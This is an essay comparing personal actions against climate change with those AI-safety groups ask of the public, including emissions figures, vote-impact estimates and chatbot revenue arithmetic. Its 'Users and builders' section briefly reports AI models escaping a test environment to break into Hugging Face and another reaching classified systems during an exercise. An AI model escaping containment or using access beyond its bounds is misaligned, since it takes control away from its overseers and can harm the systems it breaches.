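# Personal Actions Against AI Risk, Compared With Climate Change

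## What climate change gives individuals to do

Climate change and advanced artificial intelligence are both dangers that no single person controls, but worried people have very different things to do about each. People worried about the climate can eat less meat, take a train instead of a plane, insulate the loft and sort the recycling. Those worried about AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, such as loss of human control or mass-casualty misuse) are mostly asked to write to a politician, sign a petition, join a protest or talk to friends.

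People worried about AI, and those who advise them, have to decide whether this difference matters. AI may need an equivalent of eating vegetarian meals, such as giving up chatbots or boycotting a company, or perhaps campaigners should ask people for political action rather than changes to their daily lives. Climate change is the natural case to learn from because researchers have measured the effects of personal actions on it, and critics have long argued that those actions distract from what companies and governments do.

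### Actions, and beliefs about them

A *household action* is something a person does alone in daily life, as a consumer or at home, to reduce a public problem. Examples include cycling to work and buying a smaller fridge. *Political action* is any attempt to change rules and institutions, such as voting, contacting officials, petitioning, protesting or donating to campaigns. The same worry can lead to either kind of action. For example, someone who dislikes traffic fumes can leave the car at home or lobby the council for a bus lane.

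Whether people act depends partly on what they believe about the action. *Response efficacy* is the belief that an action would reduce the threat. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that one is able to take it. People often have one without the other. A woman whose parents live across the Atlantic may be sure that giving up flying would cut emissions, but equally sure that she can't do it. She may also find recycling easy but suspect that it achieves little. *Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group acting together can bring about the result, as when tenants think they could get the boiler fixed if they all complained at once.

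People seem to commit to household actions mostly according to how easy they think they are, and to collective actions mostly according to how effective they think they are. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 3,895 Americans to rate from 0 to 100 how far they could commit to 21 household actions and five collective ones, such as voting for pro-climate candidates or attending a march. Among participants who had received no information about the actions, rating a household action ten points easier went with about 6.5 points more commitment, while rating it ten points more effective went with 1.5 points more. For collective actions, the increases were 3.8 points for ease and 5.7 for effectiveness. People may call an action easy because they already mean to do it, so these results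 don't show that making an action easier would persuade more people to commit to it. But if the pattern holds outside climate, a campaign that asks only for political action depends heavily on people believing that politics works.

*Spillover* is the effect that doing or thinking about one action has on a person's willingness to do another. A man who puts solar panels on his roof and then speaks in favour of a wind farm shows positive spillover. If he doesn't speak because he thinks the panels were his share, the spillover is negative. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) compares this with the economists' distinction between complements, like the courses of a meal, which improve one another, and substitutes, like two desserts, which compete for the same space.

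### What each action saves

Climate advice covers travel, diet, home energy and recycling, and researchers have estimated how much most of the recommended actions reduce emissions. *The climate mitigation gap* (Wynes and Nicholas, 2017) drew on 39 sources on developed countries. *Quantifying the potential for climate change mitigation of consumption options* (Ivanova, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) screened 6,990 records and combined 53 studies from around the world. Both papers give savings in tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person per year, a unit that counts methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

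| Action | Ivanova and colleagues: median (range) | Wynes and Nicholas: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel: living without a car | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.6) | 2.4 (1.0 to 5.3) |
| Travel: switching to a battery-electric car | 2.0 (−1.9 to 5.4) | – |
| Travel: skipping one long return flight | 1.7 (0.7 to 4.5) | 1.6 (0.7 to 2.8) |
| Diet: vegan, or avoiding all meat | 0.9 (0.4 to 2.1) | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.6) |
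| Diet: vegetarian | 0.5 (0.01 to 1.5) | – |
| Home energy: buying renewable electricity | 1.6 (0.3 to 2.5) | (under 0.1 to 2.5) |
| Home energy: refurbishing the house | 0.9 | 0.18 for wall insulation alone |
| Recycling everything possible for a year | – | 0.21 |

Many other measures save less. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that working at home saves 0.4 tonnes on average, sharing cars 0.3, and turning the heating down by one to three degrees 0.1. A reusable shopping bag saves the least, about 5 kilograms a year, which is less than a hundredth of what a year without meat saves.

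The average carbon footprint per person is 13.4 tonnes a year in North America, 7.5 in Europe and 1.7 in Africa and the Middle East. Wynes and Nicholas take 2.1 tonnes per person as the level the world must reach by 2050 to keep warming below two degrees. Eating meat and taking one transatlantic return flight a year together produce more than that, without counting heating or driving.

Analysts calculate such figures by estimating a year's emissions from the usual behaviour and from the alternative, then taking the difference. The estimates usually cover the product's whole life, which for a car includes manufacture and maintenance as well as fuel. Where several people share a car or a house, Wynes and Nicholas divide by the average number of occupants. They also assume that people carry out each action completely, so "recycling" means recycling everything for a year. They leave out rebound,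 such as the emissions from a holiday in Thailand paid for with the money saved by selling a car.

The savings from each action vary considerably by place. An electric car's emissions depend on the power stations that charge it, and the negative end of its range in the table means that some switches raise emissions. Wynes and Nicholas estimated that buying green electricity saved almost nothing in Britain, and they describe double-counting as a known problem with such schemes in several European countries. Giving up meat saves more in North America and Australia than in Europe, and less in Asia. Ivanova and colleagues found that location, method and energy mix explained 75 per cent of the differences between estimates for the same housing measure. A single figure in tonnes is therefore useful for comparing actions as different as avoiding a flight and changing a light bulb, but it is a poor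 guide to the difference between two diets.

The method of counting emissions can affect an estimate even more than where a person lives. Wynes and Nicholas also recommended having one fewer child, which they estimated would save 58.6 tonnes a year, far more than anything in the table. They assigned each parent half of the child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on down the generations, assuming that emission rates stay roughly at today's levels. Lund University, where Nicholas works, notes that national emission cuts could shrink the effect by a factor of up to 17. Stern and Wolske (2017), in *Limiting climate change*, objected more generally that the estimates cover only what an action could technically save, and leave out how many people would change their behaviour and whether policy could feasibly help them. Apart from having one fewer child, living without a car has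 the largest estimated saving, but it is little use as advice in a suburb with no buses.

### Why people can act on the list

The effects of these actions can all be measured in tonnes of emissions, so a person can rank them. Madalina Vlasceanu, the senior researcher on the Goldwert study, says in Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* that nobody understands tonnes, which is why her team had participants compare the actions with each other. But the ranking still depends on someone having calculated the tonnes, and people's guesses can be checked against it. They often overrate recycling and underrate flights.

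People can also start right away. Wynes and Nicholas point out that a person can immediately begin driving less, whereas making power plants more efficient takes decades. Many of the actions also recur, three times a day in the case of food, so they can become habits and a single lapse matters little. Insulation and solar panels are exceptions because people install them once and they last for years.

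Other people can often see these actions, such as riding a bicycle, installing a roof panel or declining a steak, though they can't see a green electricity tariff. Visibility helps because climate change is a collective action problem, in which everyone is better off if all cut back, but each person is better off leaving it to the rest. Masley, in *For the climate, little things don't add up*, argues that people will make sacrifices only when they can see many others doing the same, and that campaigners should therefore pick a few simple rules that everybody knows. Companies also respond to people's choices. The German broadcaster DW reports that the rise of veganism encouraged firms to invest in better meat substitutes, which made it easier for meat-eaters to order the plant burger. The tonne figures above don't include effects of this kind.

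Masley mainly warns about small actions. An activity that makes up one ten-thousandth of a person's emissions is likely to make up about one ten-thousandth of the world's, and recruiting more people doesn't change the fraction. In Masley's example, if everyone on Earth stopped the microwave a second early, the total saving would be enormous by household standards but would leave the climate problem essentially unchanged.

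### Where the list came from

Industry helped write the list. In 1971, after the first Earth Day had drawn attention to pollution, the campaign Keep America Beautiful ran a television advert in which an actor posing as a Native American despaired at litter. Its slogan was "People start pollution, people can stop it." According to the online chapter *Who's to Blame?*, companies that made the littered products paid for the advert.

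In the early 1990s, William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel at the University of British Columbia devised the ecological footprint to compare what people, cities and countries use with what the planet can regenerate. The oil company BP later promoted a carbon version to the public while rebranding itself as "Beyond Petroleum". Clayton, in *Are You a Climate Culprit?*, traces the personal calculator to staff at the advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather, who pitched it to BP. In a print advert, *What on earth is a carbon footprint?* (2004), BP told readers that everyone in the world has one and directed them to its website to calculate their household's. According to WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a 'carbon footprint'* (2023), almost a quarter of a million people used the calculator in its first year, and in 2007 Oxford University Press chose "carbon footprint" as its UK word of the year.

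Schools and governments tended to recommend the less demanding actions. Wynes and Nicholas counted 216 recommendations for individuals in ten Canadian science textbooks, of which 4 per cent were for the actions they rated most effective. They also read official guides from Australia, Canada, the United States and the European Union. The only civic advice they recorded there was to spread awareness and to influence one's employer or school, with no mention of voting.

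Geoffrey Supran, who studies climate accountability at the University of Miami, told WBUR that BP seems to have meant to move responsibility from producers to consumers. He points to the portfolios of the advertising people involved, which describe a goal of focusing attention on individual responsibility, and to the tobacco, alcohol and gun industries, which had stressed consumer responsibility earlier. He concedes that researchers have not found an internal document that sets out the strategy. BP told WBUR that campaign groups, governments and news organisations had popularised carbon calculators before it offered one around 2005.

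The evidence favours Supran on the term's popularity. Clayton reports that Google searches for "carbon footprint" barely registered before the campaign and were near the top of Google's scale by 2008, and Wackernagel remembers that the subject bored people before BP took it up. The case that BP deliberately shifted blame onto its customers is plausible but still circumstantial. A former account executive told Clayton that the aim was to get people talking about how BP was confronting climate change, which is promoting the company's image rather than blaming the customer. The 2004 advert fits that account fairly well, since it also invites readers to see how BP is reducing its own footprint.

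Even if the critics are right about BP, the footprint is not necessarily a bad idea. Benjamin Franta, who heads the Climate Litigation Lab at Oxford, calls the campaign a "micro truth in a macro lie" in Clayton's article. Clayton adds that 108 fossil fuel and cement producers account for nearly 70 per cent of carbon emissions, while Sparkman and colleagues cite an estimate that 80 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions occur because of consumer demand. Both figures can be true because they count many of the same tonnes, once at the oil well and once at the petrol pump. Neither percentage measures who is better able to change things.

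Supran has a stronger argument on this point. A study at MIT found that even a homeless American has a footprint of roughly eight and a half tonnes, and when the pandemic kept much of the world at home, global emissions fell by only about 7 per cent. Ivanova and colleagues calculate a larger saving, 9.2 tonnes per person, from their ten best options together, but those include renewable electricity, public transport and electric cars, which households can choose only where companies and governments have provided the wind farms, buses and chargers. A large part of the household list therefore depends on political decisions.

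Few of the participants reject personal action outright. Supran thinks people should take all the personal actions they can. Wagner, in *Gernot Wagner on how individual actions can combat climate change*, accepts that BP popularised the footprint but thinks personal efforts still make a difference when they gain momentum across society. Participants still dispute whether attention to one's own footprint takes effort away from politics, and the history of BP's advertising campaign can't settle that question.

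### What a vote is worth

Political action is hard to measure in tonnes, but some researchers have tried. The Stanford article cites a 2021 analysis in which a single vote in a Canadian national election could be more than twenty times as effective as skipping a long flight. The article doesn't name the analysis, but the year, country and ratio match a paper by Seth Wynes (also cited in the table above) and two co-authors.

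Wynes and co-authors used Canada's 2019 federal election because the parties differed clearly on climate. The Liberals, who won, and three other parties promised policies that would cut emissions, while the Conservatives proposed to repeal the national carbon tax. *The Climate Impact of Your Vote*, a summary by the campaign group Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, puts the gap between the two leading platforms at 100 million tonnes a year by 2030. They estimated the total reduction, adjusted it for the chance that a later government would undo the policies, and divided it among voters. In *Want to make an impact on climate change?*, Wynes (2021) compares this to how a carbon calculator divides an aircraft's emissions among its passengers.

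The emissions cut credited to each voter depends on who gets a share. If only people who voted for a winning candidate count, each gets 34.2 tonnes, about 21 times the 1.6 tonnes of a transatlantic return flight. If every voter counts, as Bloomberg News' *Australia Voted for Climate Action. Here's How Elections Impact Carbon Cuts* (2022) reports, the share falls to 6.7 tonnes, or about four flights. For a return flight from London to Hong Kong, which Lund University puts at 2.97 tonnes, the ratios are about 11.5 and a little over two. Even the lowest ratio favours the vote, but elections come only every few years, and a frequent flyer has many flights to skip.

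A bigger problem is that a voter's share of the credit is not the same as the effect of their vote. Let *G* be the emissions that depend on the election, *N* the number of voters who share the credit, and *p* the probability that one vote decides the outcome. The share is *G*/*N*, while the expected effect of casting one more vote is *p* × *G*. The two are equal only if *p* equals 1/*N*. A similar assumption is tolerable for flights, because airlines repeatedly adjust their schedules to demand. But an election has a single threshold, and in a safe seat *p* is close to zero, however large the voter's share. In the same article, Wynes puts the chance of a decisive vote in the latest US presidential election at about one in ten million at best, in swing states, and advises climate donors to look for close races. In 2025 one vote decided the Quebec district of Terrebonne, until the Supreme Court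 of Canada overturned the result, but that vote settled only a seat and not the government.

The calculation also relies on party platforms to predict what governments will do. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Cool the Planet with Your Vote* (2026) repeats the calculation for the 2025 election. It divides 771 million tonnes over ten years among the 5.7 million people who voted for winning pro-climate candidates, which gives 135.4 tonnes each. The group warns that the 2025 federal budget and an agreement with Alberta may change the number, and that Canada's current policies would cut emissions by 21 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030, against a target of 40 to 45 per cent.

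Other methods rank the choices differently. 2° Investing Initiative's *A citizen footprint of your voting, investment & consumption choices* (2021), which covers Germany and the United Kingdom, found that cutting one's own consumption has a larger effect per person than voting. It still named voting as potentially the most important thing a citizen can do, because the winning party sets the course for the whole country. The twentyfold figure is best read as showing that a vote is among the largest items on the list when the race is close and the parties differ. It does not mean that everyone who votes saves 34 tonnes.

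Wynes and the co-authors also estimated the cost of cutting emissions through political donations. In 2018, voters in Washington State rejected a ballot measure for a state carbon tax. Using earlier estimates of what campaigns spend to win a vote, the researchers calculated that donations to the Yes side could have cut emissions for about $7 a ton, less than half the price of the cheapest carbon offsets they examined.

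## What people worried about AI are asked to do

Four groups concerned with AI risk publish lists of things the public can do about it. The lists contain 49 requests in total, none of which involves changing what someone buys or does at home.

PauseAI is a largely volunteer organisation that wants an international treaty to pause the development of more powerful AI. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Center for AI Safety is an American non-profit that combines research with advocacy. The Future of Life Institute is best known for calling on AI developers, in a 2023 open letter, to pause for six months. The counts below come from PauseAI's *Take action*, ControlAI's *Ways to take action*, the Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* and the Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human*, each as it stood on the date shown.

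| Group and date | Political | Social | Learning | Financial | Occupational | Household | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, April 2026 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 27 |
| ControlAI, September 2025 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Center for AI Safety, January 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute, August 2026 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| All four | 9 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 49 |

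A request counts once even if a group repeats it, and any request that depends on the reader's job counts as occupational. Social requests include joining a group, talking and sharing. Donations to campaigns are, strictly speaking, political action, but they have their own column here, as do reading and signing up for news. Someone else might sort a few items differently.

The groups make twice as many social requests as political ones, but they put most of their emphasis on politics. PauseAI calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered", and tells persuasive readers that winning over one person in government is the most important thing they can do. The Center for AI Safety's page is mostly a tool for messaging representatives. The main action for individual Americans in ControlAI's *How to Help*, as of May 2026, is to fill in an automated form addressed to their senators. The social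 requests often lead to political action too, since the friends people talk to are also supposed to act.

The groups ask for money slightly more often than the financial column shows. The Center for AI Safety accepts cash, shares and cryptocurrency through a separate appeal, *Help us mitigate AI risks*.

Most of the requests aimed at particular occupations come from PauseAI. It asks politicians to summon the heads of AI companies to hearings, and lawyers to help draft policy. It asks newcomers to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, to consider campaigning instead. It also asks people who work in AI not to work towards superintelligence. Of all the requests on the lists, this is the most like giving up flying, because it asks people to stop doing what causes the danger, but very few readers are in a position to do so.

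ControlAI's "Personal Action" heading covers making a public commitment, contacting film-makers and journalists, sharing material online and reading about the subject. None of these requires people to change how they use AI.

The closest thing to an exception comes from the Future of Life Institute, which publishes expert rankings of the leading companies in its AI Safety Index and encourages people to ask the companies directly about their performance. A customer can do that alone but keeps using the product, so it belongs in the political column as an attempt to change an institution. Outside the four groups, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport calls the boycott a good start and wonders whether Congress should act next.

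### Political tasks that take a minute

Goldwert and colleagues found that people commit more readily to household climate actions that they find easy. AI campaigners have instead tried to make political action easy. The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argued that people who see steps they can realistically take "build a habit of positive action".

Several groups now state how long each step takes. ControlAI's *Take Action* offered a one-minute email in 2025, and the group's *How You Can Help* gives times for contacting lawmakers and for a weekly task. In April 2026, PauseAI was previewing a redesigned *Get Involved* list, arranged by how much time the reader has.

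| Stated time | Request | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | Email an MP using a prepared message | ControlAI, May 2025 |
| 1 to 3 minutes | Email, write to or call a lawmaker | ControlAI, January 2026 |
| 5 minutes | Sign petitions, follow social media channels | PauseAI, April 2026 |
| 5 minutes a week | Do a small task that the campaign has chosen | ControlAI, January 2026 |
| An hour | Write to representatives, talk to a friend, post online | PauseAI, April 2026 |
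| A few hours | Phone legislators' offices, study the subject | PauseAI, April 2026 |
| A day | Attend or organise a protest, workshop or meet-up | PauseAI, April 2026 |
| Several days | Volunteer, join a local group | PauseAI, April 2026 |

Much of the work in the shortest tasks is automated. Americans enter their details in the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* form, which finds their representatives, drafts a message and sends it. Phone calls come with a script. The script in 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which ControlAI supplied, is about 70 words long and takes half a minute to read aloud. It asks a representative to support a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut their models down, to report serious incidents and to submit systems for testing before release.

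Tasks like these could replace small household actions in some respects. A worried person can do one alone at home the same evening, and doing one every week might become a habit. But people have to remember to email a senator, whereas dinner gives them a daily occasion to choose a meal without meat. Repeating the email also does less good, because the senator's staff learn little from a second email that the same constituent sends a day later. Nobody else sees the email either, though friends notice when someone orders the vegetarian option.

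Making a message easier to send can also make it less persuasive. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that politicians judge constituents' messages by their number and by the commitment senders show in taking time out of busy lives to think about what to say. They also praise tools that let supporters register concern in a minute, but a one-minute message adds to the number while showing little commitment. Numbers still matter, though. 5 Calls tells people who reach voicemail to leave their street address so that the office will tally the call, and ControlAI had helped people send over 195,000 messages by June 2026.

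Another approach is to ask people to do something demanding only if enough others do it too. The *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a campaign tied to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, asks people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledge too. Pledging takes almost no time, though the march might require a flight and a hotel. As of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged.

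### Protecting oneself

Some precautions against AI fit into home life. A family can agree on a code word, so that a fraudster with a cloned voice can't pass as a daughter in trouble. A chatbot user can switch off the setting that lets a company train on their conversations. Someone whose job looks easy to automate can save a few months' wages. None of these precautions appears on the four lists. The Future of Life Institute does mention voice cloning, which needs only a few seconds of recorded speech, but it asks people to show friends demonstrations of it.

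These precautions protect the person who takes them but leave the danger to everyone else about the same. Climate policymakers similarly distinguish *mitigation*, which reduces warming, from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm warming does. Eating less meat is mitigation, and moving the fuse box above flood level is adaptation. Insulation can be both, since it saves fuel in winter and keeps a house cooler in a heatwave.

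Comparing the AI precautions to climate adaptation makes them look more useful than they are, because they address other worries. A code word helps prevent fraud, and savings help people who are made redundant. Neither would be much use if people lost control of an advanced AI system or if someone used one to design a pathogen. Keeping software up to date comes closer, because criminals use hijacked home routers to attack other people's systems, so installing an update also protects strangers a little. But updating is ordinary good practice, and it would do very little to stop an attack planned with AI's help.

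Adaptation may deserve more attention than AI campaigners give it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, says the climate movement treated adaptation as surrender for years and came to regret it. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes harder as the number of developers grows, so society must also learn to withstand the effects. Most of that work, such as detecting epidemics early and securing power grids, falls to governments and companies, so it would add little to what people can do at home.

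### Few developers, billions of emitters

Billions of people cause greenhouse gas emissions. For AI, *Notes from the other existential risk* counts only a few frontier labs (those developing the most capable systems at a given time) and perhaps one or two dozen governments as important. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers. There seems little point in asking millions of households to stop a dangerous activity if five companies are the ones carrying it out.

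But responsibility for climate change is also concentrated in a few companies if one counts those that extract the fuel, as Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* does. Responsibility for AI is just as dispersed as for climate change if one counts users instead of developers. So the number of companies can't by itself explain why climate change has household actions and AI doesn't. The difference is that individuals contribute more directly to climate change, as a driver does by burning a litre of petrol, whereas asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't train the next model.

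The number of developers may also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would pass the European Union's threshold for its stricter rules, which is 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training. One company can train several of these models, though, and the count rises partly because the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. The paper forecast a steady 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, so most of the growth may be in powerful models behind the frontier.

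How much that matters depends on how far behind they are. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Computing power is also less concentrated than the list of five suggests. Based on Epoch AI's rough estimates, those five developers used between a third and a half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs things like recommender systems, but some of it could train models.

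AI is probably easier to regulate than carbon for now, because few companies develop it. A law can set requirements for those companies without changing everyone else's daily life. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes legislation of this kind, a permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Sanders announced in September. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* adds that cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the machinery of civilisation for trillions of dollars, and expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount in comparison. It also notes that obstruction helps reduce AI risk, whereas red tape now holds up more green projects than polluting ones.

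The objection to this optimism is that two developers are enough to start a dangerous race. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) ranks the outcomes for two developers of artificial general intelligence from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if both race, each gets 2. Each developer therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Climate change starts out the same way, but as the damage mounts, a stable climate becomes the best outcome for every country, so each has reason to cut emissions if the others will. act65 doubts that anything similar will happen with AI, because the first developer to succeed may keep the benefits.

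The rankings are assumptions, and act65 concedes a large exception: a developer that loses control of what it builds hasn't won anything, so racing alone may be worth much less than 4. The argument also concerns voluntary restraint. A law that binds both companies removes the option of racing alone, although rivals in different countries would need a treaty. Five companies are easier to regulate than five billion people, but such a law would still be hard to pass. Da Rui and Fournes point out that the industry can fund concentrated lobbying while public concern remains unorganised.

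### Users and builders

A better explanation for the lack of household actions is that the danger comes mainly from building and deploying frontier systems. The incidents that 5 Calls cites to support its bill happened during tests and did not depend on customers using the models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month earlier, an Anthropic model had got into nearly all of an agency's classified systems during an authorised security exercise.

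Users also matter because their subscriptions bring in revenue, though it is unclear how much one cancelled subscription would change. In addition, da Rui and Fournes warn that the more deeply AI systems become part of public infrastructure, the harder it will be for governments to restrain the companies that supply them. That is a reason to care about adoption by ministries and hospitals rather than by individual users. The Future of Life Institute likewise says that the companies ultimately want to sell to employers, who would use AI to replace their staff. If it is right, a purchasing manager has more influence than an individual user.

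Misuse is the clearest case in which a single user's queries could be dangerous. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example, might need only one account. But asking worried members of the public not to misuse AI wouldn't achieve much, because they are unlikely to do so anyway.

### Nothing like a tonne

Climate campaigners can rank household actions by tonnes of emissions, but AI risk has no comparable unit. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* observes that warming is objectively measurable, while AI capabilities, and especially risks, are not. According to Firstpost, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of climate change in 2023, "You just stop burning carbon". He said it was less clear what anyone should do about AI.

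Regulators count the operations used to train a model, and anyone can count the dollars they spend on a subscription, but nobody knows how to convert either number into a change in the probability of catastrophe. The relation may not be simple, since a model trained with more computing power can also have better safeguards. A query's electricity use is also measurable, but it is part of a person's carbon footprint rather than a measure of AI risk.

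Nobody can rank actions against AI risk because there is no unit for how much risk each one removes. Household actions are missing for a different reason. People need a believable explanation of how a household action helps, and for AI that explanation is weak because ordinary users are so far from the cause. People do act without measurements. They picked up litter and sorted bottles long before Wynes and Nicholas put a figure on recycling, and they vote, march and write to politicians about AI without any estimate of the effect.

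### A young movement

The AI safety movement's age might explain much of its difference from the climate movement. The Ethics Centre contrasts forty years of climate institutions with a handful of underfunded national AI safety institutes. PauseAI began in 2023 and, by its own account, has spent under $600,000 since then. A London protest that it describes as the largest on AI safety to date drew 300 people. Customs such as meat-free Mondays take time to spread, and a movement this small has had little chance to start any.

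However, environmental history suggests that household advice can come early. Keep America Beautiful's television advert appeared about a year after the first Earth Day. PauseAI is three years old and already asks people to do 27 things, including printing flyers and making memes. Its age is probably not the reason it leaves out closing chatbot accounts.

The movement may have good reasons not to ask people to give up AI. Da Rui and Fournes list being seen as anti-technology among the main dangers to their movement, and they treat supporters describing themselves in anti-tech terms as a warning sign. They want to distance the movement explicitly from general anti-AI feeling. They don't discuss non-use, but a campaign to give up AI would probably attract many of the people they want to keep at a distance. It might also put off people who use AI at work and would happily sign a petition for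 a pause. The Future of Life Institute wants a future in which AI tools empower people. For groups with these aims, the lack of household actions is partly a choice about whom to recruit, and it could easily continue as the movement matures.

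## What one person's non-use would change

Someone who stops using a chatbot deprives its developer of a little money, some data and one user, but also saves the developer the cost of answering them. If the person switches to a rival, most of these effects just shift to the rival.

| What the user brings | If the person stops | If the person switches to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A subscription fee | The company loses the fee, less the cost of serving the person | The rival gains the fee, and the industry earns as much as before |
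| Conversations to train on | The company has slightly less data | The rival gets the data, unless the person opts out |
| A place in the user count | The count falls by one | The rival's count rises by one |
| The cost of free use | The company saves money | The rival bears the cost |

People who cancel a subscription often switch to the free version instead of leaving. They still cost the company money, but they may also earn it some by seeing adverts. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) said the company's advertising business was growing rapidly.

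Conversations can help a developer improve its models, so withholding one person's probably slows the work by an immeasurably small amount. But conversations also help the developer find where a model fails or helps with something dangerous, and losing that information isn't good for safety. Anyone who mainly objects to supplying data can turn off the setting that allows training on their chats and keep using the chatbot.

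Investors treat user counts as evidence of future sales. In a weekly count, someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who chats all day, so a person who uses a chatbot less doesn't lower the count unless they stop for a whole week. A subscriber who switches to the free version still counts as a user.

A free user who leaves saves the company money, which works against the other effects of leaving. When someone in a 2024 online discussion raised the possibility of draining an AI company's money by asking endless free questions, another participant answered that the company wouldn't offer free use unless it expected to gain overall. A saboteur would need to know the company's finances better than the company does, and the company can always limit free use.

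Switching to another developer can reward the company that a person considers more careful, which may be worth doing, but the person is still using AI. It can also make developers compete harder, which few people who want AI development to slow down would hope for. After OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, it recovered with new models, aggressive price cuts and more work on AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

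### Five billionths

A $20 subscription comes to $240 a year. Slashdot, quoting the Guardian, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion at the end of November 2026. One subscriber's share is therefore

$240 ÷ $50,000,000,000 = 0.0000000048,

or about five billionths. Other ways of measuring revenue change this only slightly. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives sales of $10 billion for the third quarter, and a year at that rate would make the share six billionths. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put annualised revenue at almost $70 billion in September, but OpenAI later told investors that it ended that month at roughly $50 billion.

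A transatlantic return flight adds about 1.6 tonnes of emissions. The world emits somewhat under 60 billion tonnes a year, so the flight's share is about 0.03 billionths of the total, roughly 1/170 of the subscription's share.

That comparison is a little unfair, since it measures the subscription against one company's revenue but the flight against the whole world's emissions. The same flight would be 40 billionths of the emissions of an airline that emits 40 million tonnes a year, or about eight times the subscriber's share of OpenAI's revenue. The fractions are tiny whichever total one picks, so anyone who thinks it worthwhile to skip a flight can't dismiss cancelling a subscription merely because the share is small.

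Unlike AI use, extra carbon emissions do harm roughly in proportion to their amount. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 degrees, whoever emits it, so the 1.6 tonnes from one flight add a little less than a trillionth of a degree. Damage rises faster than temperature, but the relationship is nearly linear over a change that small. Ice sheets may also have tipping points, but since nobody knows which tonne would tip one, every tonne carries a small part of the risk.

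No such relation links revenue to AI risk. If OpenAI earned half as much, it might train its next model later, or it might raise more from investors and train the model on schedule. It might also cut its safety testing to save money. Whatever OpenAI did, a rival might build an equally dangerous system in the same month. More revenue probably means more risk on balance, because developers spend so much of their money on making systems more capable, but this is a judgement about incentives rather than a measurement.

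### Customers and investors

Customers pay for less than half of what OpenAI spends. Dina reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion in sales in the third quarter, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion.

Household subscriptions cover an even smaller part of OpenAI's costs. Consumers supplied about 60 per cent of the company's revenue at the start of 2026, but businesses had overtaken them by August, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting. In July alone, consumer revenue grew by 20 per cent and business revenue by 32 per cent. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses provided most of its current revenue (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). If consumers paid less than half of the third quarter's $10 billion in revenue, they covered under a quarter of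 the company's costs.

Investors have supplied far more money than consumers pay in a year. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, puts OpenAI's total funding at around $180 billion. At less than $25 billion a year, consumers would need more than seven years to pay that much.

Anthropic relies less on investors to cover its running costs than OpenAI does. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter. (The two companies' sales aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything sold through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.) But Anthropic has also committed to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure, according to Mills, which is more than seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

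In 2023, people who defended paying for ChatGPT often argued that OpenAI wasn't short of money, because it could sell shares if it needed another billion dollars. A subscription might raise the share price slightly, but that would only mean that existing shareholders gave up a little less of the company to raise the same amount.

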